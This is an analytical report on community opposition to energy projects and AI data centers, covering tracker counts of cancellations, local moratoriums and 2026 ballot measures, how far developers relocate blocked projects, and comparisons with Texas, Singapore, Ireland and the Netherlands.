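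In the regions covered by the study, the position of officials affected what opponents could get. In North Rhine-Westphalia, in western Germany, regional governments and local institutions often sided with activists, and several conflicts ended with companies dropping the project or repairing some of the damage. In central Appalachia, state governments mostly supported coal and gas. Opponents there relied on lawsuits and petitions, and mainly succeeded in making companies clean up existing pollution. In Norway, local authorities were more open to opponents of wind farms and power lines, and the most common results were delays or design changes.

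#### Few local beneficiaries

Dokshin's study of New York's fracking bans suggests that people who expect to earn money from a project seldom help to stop it. Wright and Boudet's result about struggling towns fits this, and so does the practice of paying communities to accept a facility. Since 1974, Japan has used a tax on electricity to subsidize towns that host power plants. Such payments may reduce opposition, but they also make every plant more expensive, so a movement can slightly raise an industry's costs even where people accept the money.

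### Does disruption help?

Protest at sites is overwhelmingly peaceful. Scheidel and colleagues recorded property damage in 7% of conflicts, sabotage in 3%, and threats to use weapons in 3%. Thiri and colleagues found violence by protesters in only 3 of 57 campaigns, too few to say whether it helps. Civil disobedience was common enough to compare, and it was linked to reprisals as well as to delay. Activists faced violence or criminal charges in 11 of the 29 campaigns that used it, and in 3 of the 28 that did not. In the atlas, opponents of a project were killed in 13% of conflicts.

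The effect on public opinion is better documented outside energy. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) covers Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Peaceful protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6% to 2.5%. For 1968, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets, to separate the effect of violent protests from the conditions that produced them. The violence probably moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, enough to decide a close election.

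Disruption without violence has more mixed effects. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found in experiments that learning about extreme protests, such as those that blocked traffic or damaged property, reduced people's support for the movement compared with learning about moderate ones. This was because participants thought the extreme protesters less moral and identified with them less. But extreme protests also attract attention that moderate ones don't.

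Attention to a protest can benefit other groups. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed the same British adults before and after a week in which Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else that week could have affected both awareness and support.

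All three studies measure the reactions of the general public, whereas the outcome of a dispute over one site may depend on a few council members and their neighbors. Violence at Brokdorf helped the West German antinuclear movement get attention, while the battle at Creys-Malville discredited the French one, which had no sympathetic courts or large party to turn to afterward. Governments can also use disruption as a reason to restrict protest. *Civic Activism in an Intensifying Climate Crisis* (Jones and Youngs, 2024) reports that as climate activists have broadened their tactics, they have met stronger repression and a civic backlash against climate action.

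### The same methods stop wind farms

Opponents of wind power use the same tactics as opponents of pipelines. According to Stokes and colleagues, the most common were court cases, legislation and physical protests. The groups were often small, and a typical American protest drew 23 people. Heatmap's *It's Too Easy to Block a Wind Farm in America* quotes Stokes as saying that the share of projects facing opposition grew from about one in ten in the early 2000s to nearly one in four in 2016.

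Opposition to wind farms was more likely in whiter communities in the United States and in wealthier ones in Canada. Stokes and colleagues call this "energy privilege", because blocking a wind farm can keep a fossil fuel plant running near poorer people. Experts disagree about how much weight to give the finding on race, according to Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?* Whatever its motives, a small group with time and access to lawyers can use a permit hearing to oppose any kind of facility.

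Local disputes over wind farms have also affected wider politics. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), Stokes studied Ontario, where the provincial government had taken away towns' power to refuse wind farms. The governing party lost 4 to 10 percentage points in voting districts close to a proposed turbine. The party that took power in 2018 canceled hundreds of renewable energy contracts. Overriding the towns got turbines past local councils, but it gave opponents a reason to vote against the government.

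Opposition of this kind seems to be growing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank that tracks protests worldwide, counted more than twice as many protests against climate measures in 2024 as in 2023, largely because of disputes over clean energy projects. In the study by Sovacool and colleagues, renewable energy was the second most contested type of infrastructure, after coal. *The Resistance Dilemma* (Hoberg, 2021) asks how the movement against pipelines might affect the shift to renewable energy. Opponents could use the courts, hearings and local vetoes that work against a pipeline just as effectively against a power line from a wind farm.

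The power to block new sites is therefore likely to favor what a region has already built. An old coal plant needs no new site, but replacing it may take dozens of wind farms and a long power line, each with neighbors who could object. Some protesters also defend the old industry directly. In Silesia, miners held underground sit-ins against plans to close unprofitable coal mines before 2015, and the Polish government backed down. It tried again in 2020, the miners protested again, and Polish coal mining is now set to end in 2049.

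## What has opposition to AI data centers stopped so far?

Data centers house computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Companies have used them for decades to host websites and store files, but the ones they want for AI are much larger and need far more electricity. The industry usually measures their size by the power they use. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, describes a $15 billion, 670-acre campus that the developer Vantage planned for OpenAI and Oracle. It would need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors produce.

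### What residents object to

Water is the most common complaint. According to Gizmodo, opponents mentioned it in more than 40% of the contested projects that the news site Heatmap reviewed, followed by energy use and higher electricity prices. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) adds noise from cooling systems and generators, and the amount of land data centers use. Residents also worry that they will pay for a data center's power lines and substations through their utility bills. In a 2026 Pew survey, 38% of Americans said data centers made home energy costs worse, and 6% saw a positive effect.

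Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, cite that survey and add evidence from Reddit. They used an AI model to classify 798 posts about data centers, then grouped the arguments against them by topic. About 43% of those arguments concerned water, power and other resources, and 34% concerned secrecy and the way officials chose sites. Reddit users are not typical of residents in the towns where companies build, but people in some of those towns also object to secrecy. In Harwood, North Dakota, the mayor signed a confidentiality agreement with a developer in July 2025. Michael Swartz, who led the opposition there, says residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began that September (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*).

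Few of these complaints are about AI itself. A developer can often answer them by changing the project, for example by reusing cooling water or agreeing to pay for grid upgrades. Egan compares the opposition to earlier fights over fracking, wind farms and power lines, in which people also objected to noise and the use of land and water.

### From a few towns to 49 states

Opponents won some of their earliest victories in local elections. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the next month. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had backed an Amazon project.

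At first the opposition was concentrated in Virginia, which had 42 of the 142 groups Data Center Watch had found by March 2025. Data Center Watch counted 396 groups by the end of that year and 833 by March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Growth then slowed sharply, and by the end of June there were 843 groups, in every state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The early figures probably exaggerate the growth somewhat, because the first count covered only 28 states.

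Fortune (2026) reported in May that cancellations also rose, from 6 in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in the first three months of 2026. The same article describes a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, where construction began a few weeks after residents voted against it.

### Comparing the counts

Three organizations publish running totals of data center projects affected by opposition. Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, which provides research to AI companies, counts projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, and Heatmap, which tracks local disputes through a paid service, count cancellations caused by community opposition. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) report Relae's latest figures, and *Data Center Cancellations Top $260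 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap, 2026) reports Heatmap's.

| Period | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
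| July–September 2026 | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Heatmap | Canceled | Not given | $130 billion |

Cancellations were still increasing in the fall of 2026. Heatmap found that companies canceled $260 billion of projects in the first nine months of the year, half of it in the third quarter. Relae counted 16 projects in the third quarter, up from 7 a year earlier. The number of disputed projects appears to fall through 2026, from 75 in the first quarter to 45 in the second and 16 in the third, but the last figure leaves out delays. Data Center Watch recorded fewer disputes in the second quarter than in the first, but the 45 projects made up more than half of the large projects it began tracking that quarter.

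Heatmap and Relae both counted cancellations in the third quarter, yet Heatmap's total is twice as large. A few very large projects could explain the difference, since four or five campuses the size of the one Vantage planned would add up to it. The trackers may also disagree about which cancellations to blame on opposition. Heatmap thinks its own total is probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose how much they expect to cost. (Johnson gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a slip for billion.)

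In 11 of Relae's 16 cancellations, opponents stopped the project through a vote or ruling by public officials. Local governments formally denied permission to seven projects and ended four more by banning data centers through zoning. Developers withdrew the other five.

### What "blocked or delayed" includes

Data Center Watch defines delay broadly. Its first report, which covered the period up to March 2025, lists a $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, as delayed, although the county had approved it in October 2024. The utility still had to build a substation and power lines, which opponents might fight. The report also lists a project in Fort Worth, Texas, as delayed, although the city council had overruled its zoning commission and approved it. If a blocked project is revived, Data Center Watch reclassifies it as delayed.

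Only $18 billion of that report's $64 billion total (28%) was for projects that had stopped. The share was probably similar in early 2026, when Data Center Watch counted 75 blocked or delayed projects and other counts found just over 20 cancellations.

Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy that sells its services to data center developers, said that permitting or changes in regulation had caused many of the delays listed in that first report. Data Center Watch had said much the same about its own figures, and the criticism is fair, though opponents often work through permits and regulations. Exponent also said that local groups had not opposed several large projects on the blocked list, whose developers had simply proposed something similar nearby.

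The second criticism is partly right. The first report describes local objections to all six of the blocked projects, and Exponent does not name any that faced none. But developers proposed new versions of two of them, Tract's in Arizona and DC Blox's in Virginia, which accounted for $14.5 billion of the $18 billion, or about four-fifths. The criticism can't be applied to the 2026 totals, which cover many more projects and which Exponent did not examine.

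### Do local restrictions stop construction?

Like the Environmental Justice Atlas, these trackers leave out projects that nobody opposed. For *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), Jason Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, instead compiled a list of 2,191 proposed data centers from public databases and air-permit records. Miklian then matched them by county with 603 moratoriums and other restrictions that local governments had adopted since January 2017.

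The 603 restrictions, 534 of which date from 2026, cover parts of 445 counties. Miklian found no data center project in 256 of those counties. Officials there may have deterred a developer who was considering the area, but they had no known project to stop. Among counties with a project, 27% adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of those without one. Counties that reacted to a new project usually did so quickly. Within six months of an announcement, 33 counties adopted their first restriction, and 9 more did so in the next six months.

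Miklian compared 898 projects with a known month of announcement to see whether early restrictions mattered. For 110 of them, a local government in the project's county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement.

| Projects | Number | Started construction by October 2026 | Difference from the first row, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction within six months | 788 | 47% | |
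| Restriction within six months | 110 | 16% | 7.9 points lower |
| Restriction, after recorded protest or other opposition | 71 | 24% | 1.4 points lower |
| Restriction, with no opposition recorded first | 39 | 3% | 20.2 points lower |

The gap between 47% and 16% is mostly due to the projects' age. Companies announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so those projects had at most ten months to begin construction. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9, or about nine fewer construction starts among the 110 projects. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.8 points lower to 2 points higher, so the restrictions may have had no effect on construction.

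Some of the restrictions could not have stopped the projects they were matched with. Miklian counted a project as restricted if any local government in its county had acted, but a city's moratorium does not apply outside the city. Many moratoriums also exempt projects already under review. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but let two projects already seeking permits continue under the old rules. Independence, Missouri, also exempted a project by the company Nebius. A restriction that covers a project probably has a larger effect than 7.9 points.

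Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects, ten of them before the restriction, six in the same month and eight afterward. The restriction can't have caused the first ten cancellations, though local anger might have caused both the cancellation and the restriction.

#### Why the gap was largest without recorded protest

Only one of the 39 projects without recorded opposition had started construction, compared with 17 of the 71 where opponents had been active before the first restriction. After adjustment, the difference is 18.8 percentage points, and its confidence interval excludes zero. Miklian had expected the opposite, that restrictions would go with the biggest drop in construction where residents had already organized.

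One explanation is that residents tend to organize against the projects that are hardest to stop. A permit application gives them something definite to fight, but it may also exempt the project from a moratorium on new applications. A vague proposal with no customer or permit application may attract no protest and still never be built.

Missing records may be another reason. Miklian took evidence of opposition from four databases, which could easily miss a crowded council meeting in a county with few reporters. The projects without recorded opposition tended to be in places with less local media. Some of the 39 counties may have had protests that nobody recorded, in which case the split reflects news coverage more than protest.

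The study therefore doesn't show that protest backfires. It doesn't show that protest works either, because it compares counties with and without restrictions, rather than similar projects with and without protest. If protesters persuaded a council to refuse one permit without passing a new rule, the project would count among the 788. In the list of restrictions, the compilers also flagged 234 of the 603 entries for further checking.

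Miklian concludes that residents do best when they act within six months of an announcement. The record of early campaigns in the Environmental Justice Atlas fits this conclusion, but projects at that stage often fail anyway, so early opposition may not explain the success in either case.

Some evidence suggests that one county's restriction encourages others. In the three months after a county adopted its first restriction, neighbors where the same opposition group was active adopted their own first restriction in 5 of 54 monthly observations, compared with about 1 in 900 across the country. Five cases are too few to be sure, and the confidence interval for the effect of sharing a group includes zero. In Iowa, Linn County paused new applications, and seven weeks after Iowa Public Radio reported this, the city of Waterloo in another county did the same. But Waterloo residents had their own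 grievance, having learned that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

### What states have done

Most permits are local, so opponents have won most of their restrictions from towns and counties. Some of these restrictions change the approval process for every later project. Loudoun County, Virginia, used to allow data centers automatically in certain zones but now decides on each one individually, Exponent reports.

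State legislators have proposed much more than they have passed. They filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, and legislators in 14 states proposed a statewide moratorium. Maine came closest to enacting one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. After the veto, MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, found that communities around the country were turning to ballot measures instead.

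New York and Texas have restricted data centers without a moratorium law like Maine's. New York issued an order, and Texas froze grid approvals. Both restrictions apply statewide, so a developer can't avoid them by moving to another town. The Texas freeze could matter more because the state has attracted so many proposals. Heatmap's $260 billion figure leaves out some of the projects stalled there.

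It is unclear how much protest contributed to the Texas freeze. Gizmodo reports that local opposition led to 25 cancellations in other states in 2025 but none in Texas. Officials also had a reason to slow approvals regardless of protest, because the state's grid operator had received a very large number of requests. Public hostility may have made the decision easier, but a freeze on grid approvals mainly addresses a shortage of power.

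### The November 2026 ballots

In June 2026, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, became the first American city to ban data centers by public vote. About 86% of voters supported the ban, according to Governing. The city council had already passed its own ban, but only another public vote can lift the one voters approved.

Many more places voted on November 3. Ballotpedia counted 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and the side that wanted limits won 40. The measures that passed included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which would rule out nearly all large AI projects.

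Miklian also tallied the results and found that the restrictive side won all 42 questions, but the press reported that Harwood had voted in favor of data centers. Both accounts are accurate because they cover different sets of questions. Miklian counted only questions specifically about data centers, while Harwood's measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings for any large development. Ballotpedia included Harwood's measure, as did Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which also counts voter-approval requirements written to stop a data center. In Redbud's final count of 45 measures, the restrictive side lost only in Harwood.

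The vote in Harwood is weak evidence that the town likes data centers. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that residents rejected the measure 325 to 105. The measure would not have affected the data center Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor argued that the new reviews would have burdened other businesses and cost too much for a town of about 940 people. Adding Harwood to Miklian's list would make the result 42 of 43.

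Between 60% and 88% of voters took the restrictive side on each of Miklian's questions, with a median of 77%. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match with earlier results, 29 had voted Republican in the 2024 presidential election. About 80% chose restriction in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, as did 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won about 65%. Opponents are more likely to force a vote where they expect to win, so these results probably overstate national hostility. The overstatement is probably small in Ohio, where a poll in October found 71% in favor of a temporary ban on new data centers.

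Most of these 42 votes did not directly stop a project. Ten were advisory, and only six were binding decisions on a particular permission or arrangement for development, including four rezonings on the same ballot in Wilmington, Ohio. Most of the rest set limits that will matter only when a developer next applies. But these limits may last longer than a council's moratorium, and the results give developers good reason to look elsewhere.

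### Cancellations and construction

Heatmap compares its total of $260 billion in canceled projects with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centers and AI in 2026. But the $800 billion is one year's spending, while the $260 billion is the full announced cost of projects that companies would have built over several years, if at all.

Power is a better common measure, but converting announced costs to power requires a guess. Two of the projects on Data Center Watch's first list, in Powhatan County and Richmond, had announced costs of about $10 billion a gigawatt. At that rate, the canceled projects would have used 26 gigawatts. But some announced costs include the computers, which can cost several times as much as the building. At $40 billion a gigawatt, the total would be only 6.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of new data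 centers to open nationwide in 2027, so nine months of cancellations would equal roughly a sixth to two-thirds of that year's new capacity.

Even the lower estimate is large, but companies surely would not have built everything they canceled. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 ended in cancellation, compared with 11% in the Environmental Justice Atlas, but many of the American projects were probably speculative to begin with.

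Construction has not slowed. The real estate firm CBRE found record building in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026). In the main American markets, capacity reached 10.9 gigawatts, with only 1.4% vacant. But CBRE listed local approvals as a constraint on new building, along with power and fiber connections. With so little vacant space, a company whose project is blocked can't easily rent instead, so the loss could hurt it more than it would in a market with more vacancies. The company also has a strong reason to try another site.

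Shortages of power and equipment delay projects too. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate found no sign of construction on up to 11 gigawatts planned for that year, although data centers usually take 12 to 18 months to build. In July, up to half of the capacity due in 2026 was still at risk of delay, according to Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026). A short moratorium may add little delay while those shortages last, but it could matter more once they ease.

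Most of the projects that companies dropped in 2026 would have opened in 2027 or later. If opposition has slowed the industry's growth, that will not show up in working capacity until then.

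## Do blocked data centers get built elsewhere?

A canceled data center slows the industry only if nobody builds the same capacity somewhere else. Daniel Aldrich, whose *Site Fights* examined where governments put unpopular facilities, expects that somebody usually will. He says in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* that developers who meet organized resistance "don't stop building: They relocate." Schrager similarly argues in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* that if one state refuses data centers, another will build them.

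Both are predictions. No study seems to have measured how much blocked capacity companies have built elsewhere, so any estimate of the replacement share, r, has to rely on what happened to individual projects, what delay costs a developer, and how companies responded when other countries limited data centers.

### What ties a data center to a place

A data center needs land, fiber-optic cables and a large supply of electricity. These matter more than tax breaks in choosing a site, at least for the largest data centers. Brookings researchers found that state incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment in counties with the largest data centers, compared with 62% in counties where the data centers are colocation facilities, in which several companies rent space. Developers of colocation facilities therefore have more to lose by leaving a state with generous incentives.

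Power is usually the hardest of these to find. A developer who leaves a site also gives up its place in line for a grid connection. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists reported waits of one to three years in the United States generally, three years in California and up to seven in Northern Virginia.

Distance from users matters less for AI than for some other services. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber and back, which adds little to the hundreds of milliseconds a chatbot typically needs to start its answer. Ordinary cloud services are less flexible about location, because providers keep live copies of customers' data in several buildings, usually within about 100 kilometers of each other. If a county blocks one of those buildings, the replacement has to be near the others.

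Training a model involves no users, so the campus can be in a desert. Thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results, so they need fast links to each other, but companies have begun to split the work between distant campuses. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta for this purpose. The need for power limits the choice of a training site, since few places can supply a gigawatt soon.

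According to the Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, the extreme demands of AI training campuses often prompt local objections, but opponents typically go on to fight every type of data center. Anger at training campuses, which are the easiest type to build elsewhere, may therefore stop data centers that have to be built in a particular area.

Much of the spending on an AI data center comes late, which makes it cheaper to abandon a site early. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of the cost. The chips usually arrive near the end of construction, and they can go into a different building.

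### Why developers leave instead of waiting

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data center, which is large but smaller than the biggest training campuses. It would be worth about $10 billion over its life in the United States. They then changed one condition at a time:

| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
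| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity costs 50% more | $221 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |

At full capacity the data center would bring in nearly $200 million a month. A year's delay would postpone more than $2 billion of income, but the owner would lose less than that because most of the money would still come in later.

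A developer that waited out a one-year county moratorium would lose about $543 million, while moving to a site where it would open three months late and pay 50% more for electricity would lose it about $400 million. Waiting is also risky because the county may extend the moratorium or turn it into a ban. An industry source in CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* says a moratorium "might as well be a ban" because speed is so important.

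By the same numbers, waiting out the year is cheaper if the only other site with enough power would set the project back 18 months. So developers move readily only as long as other sites have power available, and every new restriction or grid shortage leaves fewer of those sites. Some developers fight instead, including one that is suing the village of Lordstown, Ohio, for refusing to allow a $3.6 billion project.

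The model is only a rough guide. Its losses rise unevenly, by $353 million in the first six months of delay and only $190 million in the next six. Phillips-Robins and colleagues relied mostly on public data and think the trends are more reliable than any single figure. Their timelines start once a project has its major permits, but most local opponents act earlier. A company that has not yet ordered chips or promised a customer an opening date would lose less from a delay.

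### What happened to individual projects

It is possible to follow 15 American projects that officials refused or developers pulled from their original sites between 2022 and 2026. Five of them came back:

| Project | What happened first | New proposal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tract, Arizona | Developer withdrew | Similar project nearby | 3 months |
| DC Blox, near Richmond, Virginia | Developer withdrew | Same site, a third of the size | 3 months |
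| Starwood, Fairfax County, Virginia | County put it off indefinitely | Same site | 15 months |
| Campus in Bessemer, Alabama | City and developer agreed to change sites | Probably land next to the first site | None |
| Campus in San Marcos, Texas | City council refused it | Same city, refused again | Not reported |

Data Center Watch lists the first three, the Bessemer case comes from an article on Gondola, and the Uptime Institute describes the San Marcos one. Starwood's project won initial approval in September 2024, seven months after the company refiled.

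All five returned to the same site or one close to it. Moves between states may be just as common but are much harder to detect, because no company needs to announce that its campus in Ohio replaces one it lost in Virginia. If a developer drops a project, the technology company that would have rented it can also rent from another developer, and nobody would record that as a move.

News coverage of the other ten doesn't mention a replacement. Three of them belonged to Diode Ventures, which lost its project in Peculiar, Missouri, in 2024. It gave up a 515-acre campus outside Richmond in August 2025 (The Real Deal's *Community opposition kills Diode’s 500-acre Virginia data center plan*). In July 2026 it withdrew a third project, in East Texas, after Governor Greg Abbott took a harder line on data centers in rural areas (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Diode may have planned the later two before it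 lost the first. Still, its record suggests that a developer can keep looking for new sites and build nothing.

Microsoft's huge campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is not a replacement for the project it withdrew from nearby Caledonia. The company is still finishing the campus, Gizmodo reports, but had nearly completed it when it left Caledonia. Near Chicago, a developer withdrew a 50-megawatt project in Lisle in March 2026, the same week that Yorkville, about 50 miles west, approved a campus with roughly 66 times the floor space (The Real Deal (2026)). The timing was a coincidence, since Yorkville's campus must have been under review long before Lisle's project failed.

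The remaining six are the Lisle project, a Google project in Indianapolis, a project in Apex, North Carolina, and three smaller ones on Data Center Watch's list, in Indiana, Virginia and Oregon.

Five returns out of 15 can't be used to estimate r, because these are the cases reporters happened to follow, and developers who withdrew in 2026 have had little time to try again. Counting projects also gives a small building as much weight as a huge campus.

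Opposition can also change a project without moving it. The developer of the Stratos campus in Utah, planned at nearly three times the size of Manhattan, cut it in half after protests over water (Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026)). In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, developers dropped a revised plan because residents opposed it so strongly, but said they would instead build the 1.5-million-square-foot version that the township had already approved in 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Developers revert to 1.5M-square-foot data center proposal in Chesco* (2026)).

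### What the Texas freeze changed

Until August 2026, Texas was the obvious destination for projects that other states made difficult. The real estate data firm CoStar says developers have been concentrating on places with available electricity, political support and predictable rules, and moving into rural parts of states such as Idaho, Louisiana, Ohio and Texas. A county commissioner near Dallas complained in May that developers had "found a sweet spot in a state that has limited regulations" (Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026)).

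Some of this movement had causes other than protest. Shortages of power and land in Northern Virginia had already led developers to West Texas and Oklahoma, as lawyers explain in a podcast on Mondaq. Planned construction in the eight leading states grew from under 10 million square feet in 2021 to more than 50 million, according to Dodge Construction Network. Most of that growth would have happened without local bans.

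On August 3, Abbott ordered the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving data center connections until it had audited the projects requesting them. The audit covers the first group in line, Batch Zero, whose 250 to 300 projects would need about 200 gigawatts (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Officials think projects accounting for about 65 gigawatts of that are most likely to be built by 2032.

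The strongest developers have a reason to stay in Texas, the most permissive large state, despite its freeze on data center approvals. Projects in Batch Zero could receive most of the power available on the state's grid before 2032, and a company that leaves loses its share. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that one investor expected large, well-financed projects to wait out the audit. Developers of smaller projects began to waver within a day, and one asked whether it could still get back its fee of $50,000 per megawatt.

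The audit may not delay the larger projects that pass it by much, if the grid study stays on schedule. In August, the study's results were still due on April 9, 2027 (the law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*). ERCOT had already planned most of the audit's checks and moved them to the start of the process. Its staff hoped to file their reports by December 10 (Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*). The state regulator also let ERCOT keep processing large projects during the audit, the law firm Pillsbury reports.

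Companies that fail will mostly be those that can't prove they control a site or have ordered equipment. Their projects would add many gigawatts to the lists of cancellations, but few would have opened anyway.

Texas and other states tightened their rules at the same time. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of the country's largest data center market, voted to pause new applications, the trade site DCD reported. Developers still have plenty of places to try, since Miklian found restrictions in only about one in seven counties.

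Blocked data centers may move to the places least able to object. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) finds that communities that successfully oppose data centers tend to be slightly whiter and somewhat richer than average, and that poorer communities with more nonwhite residents are almost entirely absent from this group. Carbon Direct, now called Relae, advises developers. If displaced projects go where resistance is weakest, as Aldrich found with earlier kinds of facilities, these poorer communities will receive a growing share.

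### Making power on site

A developer that can't get a grid connection can also stay where it is and generate its own power from gas. Projects that bring their own power are exempt from the Texas freeze, according to TechSpot. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, which serves OpenAI, builders are finishing a 1,015-megawatt gas plant for the first ten buildings, Industrial Info Resources reports.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site power can get a data center running a year or more sooner, which by their model is worth more than $500 million. But on-site power usually costs more than grid power, and gas turbines are scarce. The manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. Powering a campus of several gigawatts this way is also difficult, so most operators use on-site plants only until the grid connection arrives.

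A data center can avoid the grid by building its own gas plant, but the plant gives neighbors something else to oppose. It needs a pollution permit, and problems with those permits helped delay Oracle's campus in New Mexico. In Ohio, Muhlenberg Township introduced a 12-month moratorium after residents raised concerns about an off-grid campus, the Uptime Institute reports. Texas told its environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen says the agency kept issuing them, which the agency denies, according to The Texas Tribune.

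### Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands

Three countries limited data centers before American states did, mainly because they were short of electricity or land. The figures below are approximate, and the Irish ones show average power use rather than capacity.

| Place | Limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Paused new data centers from 2019 to early 2022 | 1 gigawatt in 2021 | 1.4 gigawatts in 2024 |
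| Johor, Malaysia | None at first | 10 megawatts in 2021 | 350 megawatts running in 2024, and over 1 gigawatt planned |
| Ireland | Restricted new grid connections from late 2021 | 460 megawatts in 2021 | 800 megawatts in 2024 |
| Amsterdam area | Paused in 2019–20, then capped growth | 350 megawatts in 2019 | Over 500 megawatts in 2024 |

Capacity continued to grow in every restricted place, because companies finished what officials had already approved, as Swedish utilities did with their reactors.

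Singapore is the clearest case of displacement. Johor is across a narrow strait, so a data center there can serve Singapore's users with almost no added delay, and land and power are cheaper. In the five years before the pause ended, Singapore had made room for 14 data centers totaling 768 megawatts, or about 150 megawatts a year. At that rate, a three-year pause would have held back roughly 450 megawatts. Johor had about 350 megawatts running by 2024, so displaced projects could in principle account for all of it.

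They can't account for the gigawatt or more that companies planned to add. Much of that demand came from the worldwide AI boom, including from Chinese companies that wanted to use American chips they could not buy at home. Singapore would have struggled to fit such large campuses. After it reopened to new data centers, it awarded only 80 megawatts among four operators in 2023. Johor has also become more selective. In 2024 its officials began rejecting applications for data centers that they thought would use too much power or water.

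Ireland's electricity regulator told grid operators in November 2021 to judge new data centers by whether they were in a congested area and could generate their own power. In practice, this kept most new data centers out of the Dublin area. Existing data centers and those with signed contracts kept expanding, and their share of Irish electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Data centers also multiplied in other European cities, but demand was growing across the continent, so it is impossible to say how much of that growth would otherwise have gone to Dublin. In December 2025 the regulator began allowing new connections again for developers who supply generation or storage to match their demand.

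Protest played a larger part in the Netherlands. Meta planned a 200-megawatt campus on farmland at Zeewolde, and in March 2022 a local party that opposed it won the town's election. Meta paused the project that month and abandoned it in July. By then the national government had halted new data centers larger than 10 hectares and 70 megawatts. It later allowed them only in two areas that already had large ones, which steered the biggest projects toward towns that had accepted them before.

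Meta also announced a campus of similar size in Spain in March 2022, two weeks before the pause at Zeewolde. It probably wasn't a replacement, because choosing and planning a site takes longer than two weeks. Dutch grid shortages would probably have pushed some projects abroad anyway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits of up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands, compared with under three in Malaysia. They also mention developers turning from Germany to Belgium because of the German backlog.

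### Leaving the United States for the Gulf

A ban in one county rarely gives a company reason to leave the country, since moving to another state is quicker, but delays across the whole United States might. The Carnegie model estimates what the same 100-megawatt data center would be worth in each of ten countries, and the United States ranks second, after the United Arab Emirates. With a one-year delay nationwide, it would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada.

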